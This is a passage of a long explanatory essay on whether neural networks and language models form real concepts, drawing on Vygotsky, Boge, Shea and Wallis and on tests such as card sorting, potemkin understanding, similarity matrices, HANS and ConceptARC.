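Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues found units in it associated with trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the pictures contained. These units therefore functioned partly as a concept would. But the researchers also found units that produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with violet smudges, and that the network had therefore learned which pixels go together and nothing about beds.

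This inference is too quick, because the smudges may come from a fault in how the network paints. Such a fault need not be part of its category of beds, just as a draughtsman's shaky line need not be part of his concept of a horse. To show that the smudge is part of the category, we would need evidence that the network uses smudges as evidence of a bed. The definition is also weak because a single failure on a task outside $T$, however strange the task, turns a concept into a proxy. People who have a concept also fail to use it in some tasks, as the adults who failed the block test did, so a failure should count only on tasks where a person with the concept would normally succeed.

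Boge's second argument is that training towards a single fixed objective leaves too little room for a concept to grow. His example, from Gadi Singer of Intel, is a student who starts a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics" and then connects it with one new idea after another. The argument seems less convincing for language models than for the image networks Boge discusses. Predicting text is one objective, but the text covers epigenetics and its connections along with many other subjects, and post-training adds further objectives. Boge allows that attributing concepts to networks may become much more defensible as they take in several kinds of input.

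In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) looks instead at the steps a system takes. A step is content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular input and output represent. Examples are going from a certain arrangement of fur and whiskers to "cat", or straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". Neither step would help a system classify or reason about parrots. Other steps work whatever the content. The step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" works just as well for robins. Shea thinks that ordinary deep networks mostly take content-specific steps, and that human concepts are powerful because the same concept can take part in both kinds. We can recognize a cat at a glance and also reason about cats as we would about anything else.

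Later work partly supports this and partly undermines it. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that researchers trained to follow variables through short computer programs. Early in training it relied on shortcuts tied to particular content, but it later developed a general mechanism that worked whichever variables were involved. So training alone can produce steps of the general kind. The evidence from language models is more mixed. One study found a general mechanism for syllogisms that the model's knowledge of the world could override. People similarly accept an invalid argument more readily if they believe its conclusion.

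Shea's distinction concerns how a system uses a category it already has, which bears on recombination but not on which things belong in the category. A person who wrongly thinks that "mur" means "triangle" can still reason logically about murs. If she is told that every mur is hollow, she will conclude that every triangle is hollow, and her inference is valid even though she has the wrong blocks in mind. Similarly, a language model could pass a logic test full of sentences about harm and still be wrong about what counts as harm.

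Freiesleben suggests that a network might pick out something real and useful that no person has a word for, a possibility that the contrast between concept and pseudoconcept leaves out. He cites 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues indicating that image networks use textures that help predict what is in a picture but that people don't use. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so "smartphone" became a human concept only recently. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that single units do not store them. He also allows that having a concept can be a matter of degree. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, for example, has learned addition to some extent.

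A non-human concept could pass the tests for recombination, revision and internal use and still be the wrong one for our purposes. Calling the network's grasp shallow would then be misleading. But the practical problem would be much the same as with a shortcut, because people reading the network's output would assume it uses the word as they do.

### Wallis and primitive thinking

Wallis doubts that language models sort things into categories at all, and likens text completion to "primitive thinking". He draws on an interview from the fieldwork of Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria. The interviewer showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which of them could go by one name. The man grouped all four together. When the interviewer suggested that the hammer, saw and hatchet were tools, he agreed but said that you still need wood to build anything.

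Wallis reads this as thinking about the work to be done, without a category of tools. But the man's reply separates tools from wood, so he seems to have had the category and thought it a poor answer to the question. The story is evidence of how he preferred to group things, not of what he was unable to do. It doesn't help test a language model either, because a model trained on the writing of schooled people is likely to give the schooled answer, whatever process produces it.

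Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, also distinguishes detecting from recognizing. A telescope with a light sensor could switch on a lamp when the first star of the evening appears. To someone who knows about planets, the lamp means that Venus is up, but the device only reacts to light. To recognize Venus, on Wallis's account, a system must connect what it senses with a thing in a model of the world. Similarly, a child who carries bricks for a bricklayer may, after enough towers, remember that a pyramid comes after three blocks and fetch one without any idea of a tower. Wallis thinks that language models predict the next move in a conversation in this way, and that many of their failures come from practices they have not picked up, such as adding very large numbers, which they once could not do.

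His chess example misreads the opening "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". He takes "Nf3" and "Nc6" to be the same knight at different times and places, and says that the tokens alone could not reveal this. The order of the moves shows that the first is White's knight and the second is Black's. The list contains more information about the pieces than he supposes, so keeping track of them would help a network.

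Millière and Buckner describe a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip one square, the network's next moves fitted the new position. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that completing a sequence requires no model of the things in it. Later studies, however, suggested that the network worked out the board using many local rules that sometimes conflicted, rather than a single consistent procedure. In that respect it resembled a complex. Wallis may therefore be right that completion can often succeed without concepts, but his choice between practices and symbols leaves out networks like this one.

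### Are human concepts any different?

Many human categories might fail these tests too. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein found no feature shared by all board games, card games and ball games, only overlapping likenesses, which he called family resemblances. Vygotsky similarly compared complexes to family names, and he remarked that adults often think in complexes. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave the idea of family resemblance experimental support. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. In the prototype theory that grew out of this work, a prototype may be a best example or a summary of typical features, and membership in a category is a matter of degree.

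If that is right, asking whether a network's "chair" is a true concept holds the network to a standard that people's "chair" does not meet. Millière and Buckner describe the same disagreement over recombination. Some researchers demand the guaranteed competence of an ideal logical system, while others compare networks with real people, who are less systematic than such a system.

The best reply is that people can switch to an explicit rule. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though the same people know that both are odd and that oddness has no degrees. A preference for typical examples therefore does not show that a strict rule is missing. We can also let a definition overrule appearances, as when we accept that a whale is a mammal. On Shea's account, this is possible because we can use the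 concept that responds to a familiar look in reasoning that ignores that look. Resemblance has trouble explaining combined concepts, too. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so combining the two prototypes does not give the right answer.

The reply works only where there is a rule to switch to. Nobody has a rule for "game", and the value-laden categories are more like "game" than "odd number". Even for defined categories, being able to state the rule is not enough if cases are still sorted by resemblance when the two conflict.

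For this reason, the marks cannot apply to every category in the same form. If a category has a definition, a counterexample that refutes the rule should change the whole category. That would be too large a change for a category that rests on resemblance, since someone who learns that one unusual pastime is not a game should reconsider similar pastimes but not chess. The other marks still apply, because a person's idea of a game survives translation into another language and combines with other ideas in "an illegal game" or "a game for two". For categories of this sort, it is fair to compare a network's judgements with people's, including their hesitations over borderline cases.

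### Understanding and reference

Whether a network has the concept of a mur is a separate question from whether its word "mur" refers to anything. A speaker can borrow a word's reference from others without being able to sort the things it refers to. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. Conversely, an image network could sort elms from beeches by exactly the features a botanist would use and have no words at all.

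Understanding is harder to separate, because people mean several things by it. Some philosophers think that a system understands a word if the word plays the right part in its inferences, so for them the test of recombination is also a partial test of understanding. Others require consciousness. Boge gives two reasons for caution about concepts in networks, the lack of evidence that networks are conscious and the poor connections between their categories. His case studies rely mainly on the second, which is more useful here because experiments can examine the connections. Even someone who is sure that no machine understands anything can ask whether a network sorts the blocks by size or by shape.

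## Psychological tests and comparisons with people

Psychologists have many tests of how people sort things, and several research groups have given such tests to neural networks. Some tests have human results for comparison, and a few have a theory of what each kind of mistake means. It is less clear whether a mistake means the same thing in a machine, and most disputes about the results are about this question.

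### Vygotsky's scheme applied to networks

An early study, from 2018, applied Vygotsky's account of concept formation to Inception-v3, a neural network that recognizes what is in a photograph. It examined whether a machine could learn in a way that matches what psychologists have observed in people. The study found both similarities and differences, and concluded that Vygotsky's model exposes important limitations in the learning methods then popular. An image network is in one respect a better subject than a language model, because colours and textures can serve as the concrete links that a complex needs. But Inception-v3 has no words beyond the fixed list of labels it learns, and it cannot use a word to direct its own sorting, which was the part of the block experiment that interested Vygotsky most.

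In *The Problem of Concept Learning and Goals of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chuganskaya, Kovalev and Panov (2023) asked whether the things a language model reasons about are concepts in the psychological sense. They adapted two sets of diagnostic tests, one by "Kettel" (presumably Raymond Cattell) and one by Rubinstein. They sorted the models' wrong answers into several types and matched these to the distortions of conceptual thinking that psychologists in Vygotsky's tradition had described. The best-known classification in that tradition comes from Bluma Zeigarnik, who had worked with Vygotsky. In her scheme, a patient whose level of generalization has dropped might group a cup with a table because cups stand on tables. A patient whose generalization is distorted might group a clock with a river because both run.

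Sorting errors this way is more informative than counting them, since the cup and the table look like part of a complex and the clock and the river do not. The same type of error can still have different causes. A language model might put "cup" with "table" because the two words often occur close together in text, which is not the patient's reason. Chuganskaya and colleagues also suggested using such tasks to train models. Such training might improve the answers, but it would make the tests less useful, because a trained model could get them right in many different ways.

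Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the language models available in mid-2023 are several generations old. More recent Vygotskian work has relied on argument. Wallis disagrees with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding what people are saying. Wallis thinks that someone would first have to teach a model to use language to represent things. He makes a similar point about vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for snakes and cheetahs. The calls alone do not establish that the monkeys represent these animals, though observers treat them as evidence that they do. Likewise, using the right word does not establish that a model represents what the word refers to, so the more informative tests require something besides the word.

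### A rule that changes without notice

Vygotsky's examiner learned most from what people did after a correction. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, from the 1940s, also measures this. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave it to ten models as part of a set of tests called NeuroCognition. On each turn, the model must match a card, such as one with three red stars, to one of four others by shape, colour or number. It learns only whether its answer was right and has to work out the rule from that. After five right answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The easy version has six rules in succession and allows 64 answers. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule, and has eight rules in succession and 96 answers.

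If a model needs $g_i$ answers to complete rule $i$, including the five right ones at the end, it earns $5/g_i$ for that rule. It earns nothing for a rule it does not complete. The final score is the average over all $N$ rules:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \frac{5}{g_i},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of completed rules. Haznitrama and colleagues worked out the human score they used for comparison without testing anyone. A healthy person who eliminates rules logically makes at most two mistakes in the easy version before finding the right one, so the worst score is $5/7 \approx 0.71$. On average such a person would do better. The first rule takes no mistakes, one or two, each with equal probability. After each change, following the old rule costs one mistake, and choosing between the other two costs a second mistake half the time. The average comes to about 0.79. Real people get tired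 and lose track, so some would do worse than either figure.

Eight of the ten models scored above 0.71 when they read descriptions of the cards. The table gives scores for some of them on the easy version and on Raven's matrices.

| Model | Card sorting, text | Card sorting, pictures | Raven's matrices, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
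| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| People | 0.71 (calculated worst case) | 0.71 (calculated worst case) | 0.81 (measured average) |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, clearly drop a rule when it stops working, almost as fast as possible. Grok 4.1 Fast does so only when the cards are described in text. The rules are the same in the picture version, so its trouble is probably with the pictures.

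With pictures, some of the weaker models went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Qwen3-VL did this on 79% of the relevant turns in the hard version. Others found the right rule, gave three right answers in a row and then stopped following it. Some of these mistakes may come from losing track of earlier moves. When Haznitrama and colleagues supplied a running summary of those moves, GLM 4.6V's score rose from 0.19 to 0.43 on the easy picture version, though the average gain across six models was not statistically significant.

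The good scores are evidence that the models meet one criterion for having a concept, which is that a counterexample should overturn the rule. But card sorting is easier than Vygotsky's test in two ways. Shape, colour and number are all familiar properties, so the model only has to choose among rules rather than form a new category. The model also sorts each card once and never has to correct an existing group, so it can pass by following whichever property fits the latest feedback.

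A single score supports only limited conclusions, as the last column of the table shows. In people, the block test and Raven's matrices correlate moderately. Among these ten models, Qwen3-VL was the best at the picture matrices and the worst at sorting cards from text. Card-sorting scores also hardly predicted how well the models coped with changes of task in conversation (the correlation was 0.24, far from significant with ten models). Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists validate a test for a particular population, and that nobody has done this for language models. They therefore don't infer that a model with a human-like score has a human-like mechanism.

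### Defining a concept and using it

Vygotsky distrusted definitions because a child can repeat one without having the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a systematic test of whether language models do the same. With $\mathcal{F}_h$ again standing for the human interpretations of a concept, and $f^*$ for the correct one, a keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

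$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

Answering the keystone questions correctly shows that a person has the concept, but a model might answer them correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built. Like a pseudoconcept, it matches the real concept on the cases people usually check, but it doesn't have to come from a particular kind of process, as a pseudoconcept does.

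The researchers used definitions as the keystones. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and asked seven models to define each one. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

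After giving a correct definition, the models had an overall error rate of 40% both for producing examples and for editing them. The published figure for classification is 0.55, which is double the actual error rate of about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that pure guessing, which would be right half the time on these questions, would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post also halves the other two rates to 20%, which is a mistake because the researchers doubled only the rate for classification.

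A more serious objection in the post is that nobody gave people the same questions. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors, and they support this with examples. Their whole argument depends on this claim, which Vygotsky disputed. He thought that pupils who learn a definition by heart often cannot apply it. If he was right, a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. The gap between defining a concept and using it would then be a known human failing, and the open question would be how much larger it is in models. The critic guesses that people's error rate would be below 20 to 30%, which seems likely for anyone who could give all 32 definitions.

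Some of the answers are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, the examples were 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists hired online decided which biases each one showed. When a model's answer about the sunk cost fallacy differs from theirs, the model may be wrong, or the case may be unclear. Rhyme schemes and dominant strategies don't have this problem. The researchers also addressed the objection that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding, by requiring several correct classifications as well before they counted a concept as understood. The models did only modestly better on the remaining questions.

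A model that fails to apply its definition might be consistently following a different rule, or it might be following no single rule. To find out which, the researchers asked models for an example or counterexample of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether it fitted. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 30%. Guessing would give 50%. This looks more like a complex than like one mistaken rule, because a model that followed one mistaken rule should classify its own examples as correct. Newer models that reason step by step had far fewer conflicts, about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they check each example against the definition. But consistent answers alone are weak evidence of a true concept, because a network that classified every triangle as a mur would produce triangles as examples and then consistently classify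 them as murs.

The paper also has a more general test, which gives the opposite ranking. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. On this measure o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3. The researchers treat every disagreement between answer and grade as a failure of understanding and call the resulting rate a lower bound. But in one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. Someone who understands cousins perfectly well can lose count of generations, so some of these disagreements are probably slips.

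### Physical concepts drawn on a grid

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, also compared definition with use, and they did test people. They chose 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. In the verbal part, a model read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name and other telltale words removed, then picked the concept from four options. In the harder part, it made the same kind of choice after seeing three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a before and an after. For gravity, some pairs resembled an apple falling from a tree, and others showed something rolling down a slope, an orbit or the curved path of a thrown object.

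Five annotators drew the grids for a core set, with 200 questions for development and 200 for the final test. Another 200 questions used existing grid puzzles that reminded the annotators of something in physics. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and guessing would score 25%.

| | Definitions or photographs | Core grids (test set) | Existing puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 24 | 30 |
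| GPT-4 | 95 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-4o, from pictures | 94 | 45 | 37 |
| o1, from pictures | not tested | 43 | 35 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | not tested | 47 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 30 | 55 |
| People | not tested | 90 | 78 |

GPT-3.5 recognized nearly every concept from its definition but did no better than chance on the core grids. For the human results, three people who had not helped design the task answered each question. They could look up the definition of any concept they had forgotten, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On the existing puzzles, they thought none of the four options was adequate in about a tenth of the cases they examined, and their accuracy on those cases fell to 33%.

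The models had the relevant facts. GPT-4's verbal descriptions of concepts covered 90% of the core properties that the annotators had drawn. But when GPT-4o described the four options before choosing, its score on the development set fell from 52% to 46%. This is close to what Vygotsky called empty verbalism, because the models could state a concept without this helping them recognize it in unfamiliar surroundings.

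Another explanation is that the models misread the grids. Yu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to describe the colours, shapes and positions of the objects in 60 pairs, and it was right 86.7% of the time. They conclude that the grid format is not the main obstacle. But each question has three pairs, so if that rate applies to each pair and the errors are independent, GPT-4o reads all three correctly in only $0.867^3 \approx 65\%$ of questions. Misreading could therefore explain a good part of the gap between GPT-4o and people, though probably not all of it.

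A third possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 failed on the hand-drawn grids because it treated the task as a different kind of puzzle. It tended to look for an exact rule that would turn the first grid of each pair into the second. Such a rule can usually be found in the existing puzzles, where the model scored 55%, but not in the hand-drawn grids, where a falling apple only roughly illustrates gravity.

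GPT-4's score fell from 41% to 33% after nine worked examples with other concepts, and training two small open models on grid data made little difference. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to something missing from pretraining, but a few examples and two models with seven or eight billion weights each are thin evidence for that. The newest model they tested, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, as do the newest models in the potemkin tests, so neither set of scores shows how well current systems would do.

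### Comparing judgements of similarity

The tests so far have right answers. Another approach asks whether things that seem alike to people are also alike inside a model. Researchers ask people to rate how similar two things are, for every pair in a set. With four items, say a robin, a penguin, a hammer and a saw, there are six pairs. For $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$. The ratings go into a table called a similarity matrix. To make the corresponding table for a model, researchers feed it each item, record its internal activity as a list of numbers $h_i$, and compute a similarity for each pair, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

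$$m_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

They then calculate the correlation between the two tables over all the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's similarities rise and fall exactly with people's.

The method goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who placed items in a space so that the distances between them matched people's judgements of similarity. Colours placed this way formed a circle. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that human concepts may be points in a space with very many dimensions. Distances in this space can explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, and differences between points can represent relations. If this view is right, comparing the two tables is a sensible way to compare concepts, and working with lists of numbers does not rule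 out a network having concepts.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models a reverse dictionary task, in which they read a description and supply the word. The models could infer the concept, and their internal activity converged on a structure that stayed much the same across contexts. That structure predicted people's judgements well and corresponded to patterns of activity in the human brain. A system trained on words can therefore acquire much of the organization of human concepts without seeing or handling anything. It is less clear whether the models apply their categories as people do, because both the task and the training material consist of verbal descriptions.

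Other researchers infer similarities from choices. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues reported a study in which language models, including one that could process images, picked the odd one out of three objects. They derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects. People could easily interpret many of these dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or food. The results resembled those from people and corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to particular kinds of object. This task is closer to sorting than measuring internal activity is, because the model has to decide which objects belong together. However, nobody tells the model which property to use, so its choices show which similarities it relies on by default but not whether it could ignore them to follow a rule.

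Chen Shani and colleagues found a weaker match in 2025 when they looked within categories. They compared language models with classic data on how people group items and how typical each item is of its group. The models' groups broadly matched people's, so birds went with birds and furniture with furniture. But within a group the models only weakly reproduced people's sense that some members are better examples than others. Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping by adding its complexity to a measure of how much detail it loses:

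$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D.$$

Here $I(X;C)$ measures how much information the categories $C$ keep about the items $X$, $D$ is the average spread within a category, and $\beta$ sets how much that spread counts. The models' groupings had lower scores than people's, meaning they were more efficient. One interpretation is that human categories serve purposes other than efficiency, such as acting and explaining. However, much of the comparison used the numbers a model assigns to a word before processing any context. Later layers may distinguish a robin from a penguin better.

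A high overall correlation can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose there are ten animals and ten tools, and people rate every animal-tool pair 1 out of 10. They spread their ratings of pairs within each group evenly over 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A model that registers only whether two things belong to the same group gives 1 to all 90 pairs within groups and 0 to the 100 mixed pairs. Most of the variation in people's ratings lies between those two sets of pairs:

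$$r^2 = \frac{\frac{90}{190}\cdot\frac{100}{190}\cdot(7-1)^2}{\frac{90}{190}\cdot\frac{100}{190}\cdot(7-1)^2 + \frac{90}{190}\cdot 2} \approx 0.90,$$

where 7 is the average rating within groups and 2 is its variance. The correlation is therefore about 0.95, although the model treats a robin and a penguin as identical. Comparing items within one category is a much harder test.

### Do models converge on one representation?

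Models also resemble one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality. One of their arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. If they are right, the worry about look-alike categories should diminish as models improve, because capable networks would have fewer ways to divide up the world.

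Their main measure looks at neighbours. For each of $n$ items, such as a photograph and its caption, they found the $k$ items that the vision model represents as most similar, $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ that the language model represents as most similar, $N_k^B(i)$. They then averaged the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were around 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

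In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that the usual measures exaggerate convergence, because similarity scores tend to rise with network size alone. They estimated how high the scores would be for unrelated representations and corrected for this. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. On this evidence, two models may both place a robin nearest to other small birds but organize animals as a whole quite differently.

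The choice of items also affects the result. In a small, varied collection, a beach photograph's nearest neighbour is likely to be the only other beach, and two very different models could agree on that. With thousands of beaches, they would have to agree on finer differences between beaches.

Even if models converged completely, that would not show that they had human concepts, because networks that learn from the same web pages can pick up the same shortcuts. The hypothesis also depends on there being a single reality for representations to converge on. This is plausible for birds and beaches but much less so for "fair" or "harmful", where people who know all the facts still disagree.

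### Why matching similarities cannot rule out a pseudoconcept

A child who collects triangles by comparing each one with the sample may judge similarity just as an adult does, and would then produce the same similarity matrix. But unlike the child, the adult can follow a rule even when it conflicts with similarity. Similarity ratings don't measure this ability, because people are only asked to judge how alike things are.

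Networks that follow different rules can also produce identical similarity matrices. In the training set where every mur is a triangle and no other block is, one network might represent only whether a block is tall and narrow, and another only whether it is a triangle. Their similarity scores would match for every pair of blocks, so the correlation between their matrices would be exactly 1. A correlation between a network and people on these blocks would therefore not show whether they follow the same rule, however many people took part.

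Piantadosi and colleagues hold that a point in the space gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, so they don't claim that distances are enough. They illustrate this with fractions. Many computers store a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, so that one half becomes $(1,2)$. The first number is the numerator only because the program adds and multiplies pairs by the rules for fractions. Another program could store the same pairs as positions on a map. The stored numbers would be identical, but the first program would treat $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ as the same quantity, while the second would treat them as different places.

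## Tests that change the surface and keep the meaning

A network that relies on a shortcut can match the scores, and even the similarity matrix, of one that follows the intended rule as long as the misleading cue is present. Researchers can test for this by removing the cue or making it point to the wrong answer, while keeping everything relevant to the right answer the same. If the network's answers change, they depended on the cue.

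### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose a network is learning to recognize cows, and most of the cows in its training photographs are standing on grass. Let $s$ be the network's score for the right answer and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ the probability it assigns to that answer. The usual measure of error is $-\log p$, and the push that training gives to the score is

$$-\frac{d(-\log p)}{ds} = 1-p.$$

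At the start the network is guessing, so $p$ is 0.5 and the push is 0.5. Green is easy to detect, and once the network has used it to raise $p$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, which leaves little push to learn what a cow looks like. A cow on a beach would still cause a large error, but a few such photographs among thousands have little effect.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that more data seldom removes such a shortcut, because the cows in the new photographs are usually on grass too. Which cue is easiest also depends on the network. In the stars and moons example, a convolutional network could not have relied on position, because it looks for the same patterns all over a picture.

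A network that has learned a shortcut still generalizes, though not as its developers intended. Image networks have confidently labelled an abstract pattern of curves as a guitar. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, partly from a metal token in the picture. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, this worked fairly well until researchers tried the network on X-rays from new hospitals.

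### Inference from shared words

In 2019 the language model BERT was among the best at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 84% accuracy on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such models simply answered yes whenever every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge". It still gives yes if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", although the right answer is then no.

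MNLI's training set did little to discourage the word-overlap rule, since 2,158 of its pairs supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a network could handle them by learning a separate rule for "not".

McCoy and his colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, the word-overlap rule or one of its two narrower versions gives the wrong answer. BERT scored at least 95% when the rules were right, but only 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules when they were wrong. A model that was only guessing would have scored about 50%, so scores this far below chance are more informative than merely poor ones. People recruited online scored 76%, and did equally well whether the right answer was yes or no. Three linguists averaged 97%.

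BERT probably had the information it needed to tell subjects from objects, since it did well on tests of verb agreement, which require that distinction. But it got none of the pairs right when the two sentences differed only in that subject and object had swapped places. McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs of the same types as those in HANS, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%.

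That could mean BERT had given up the word-overlap rule or had learned the new types one by one. To find out which, the researchers left some types out of the added examples and tested BERT on those. Its score on one withheld type, in which the first sentence ends with a relative clause, rose from 18% to 84%, so it had learned something general. But on valid passive pairs, such as the first one about the judge and the actor, its score fell from 100% to 0%. The added examples included passive pairs whose answer was no, and BERT had apparently learned that a passive first sentence means no. In Hanfmann and Kasanin's terms, the counterexamples overturned the rule for some types and replaced it with another shortcut for others.

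HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model might score high because it was trained on the test itself. Newer studies of shortcuts therefore use other material.

### Sentence templates and subject areas

A question's grammatical form can also serve as a cue. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If questions of this form usually ask about geography, a model could learn to name a country whenever it sees that form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

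They tested this by creating the cue themselves. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts, covering 17 kinds of relation, and gave each relation its own sentence template. They then trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples and varied the wording. They also put pairs from one subject into a template from another, such as a city and its country into the template for an artist's genre. The table gives the percentage of correct completions for the largest model after instruction training.

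| Wording | Subject's own template | Another subject's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84 | 50 |

The nonsense question about Paris is unusual, since random words brought the score down to 13%. The drop from 94% to 40% is hard to interpret because the researchers, to avoid giving hints, had worded all the templates as vague statements that one thing is connected with another. The meaning of such a sentence doesn't indicate whether "Paris" should lead to a country, a river or a famous resident. The template was the only clue to which relation the researchers wanted, so a sensible learner would have used it too. The antonyms are better evidence, because they reversed the meaning of the sentence and the model still completed it in the same way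 93% of the time.

The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link when the link holds perfectly in the training data. To see whether ordinary training also produces it, Shaib and colleagues tested existing models with templates from a public collection of instructions. OLMo-2-7B's score at judging the mood of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the question used a template from a different task. The much larger Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed on a set of inference pairs similar to MNLI, scoring 84% with the usual template and 81% with another. So the shortcut depends on the model and the task, and it may well weaken as models improve.

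### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

In the studies so far, researchers had to infer a model's rule from its mistakes. Prompting the model to state its rule is more direct. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 such puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different".

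In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the grid puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit. One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the middle one. Claude gave the right answer, but its rule was to find the values that occur least often, put them in ascending order and take the second smallest. The "values" are the digits that stand for colours when a grid is written as text, and the puzzle's designers had assigned them arbitrarily.

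With grids written as text, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Scoring only the answers therefore overstates how much the models resemble people.

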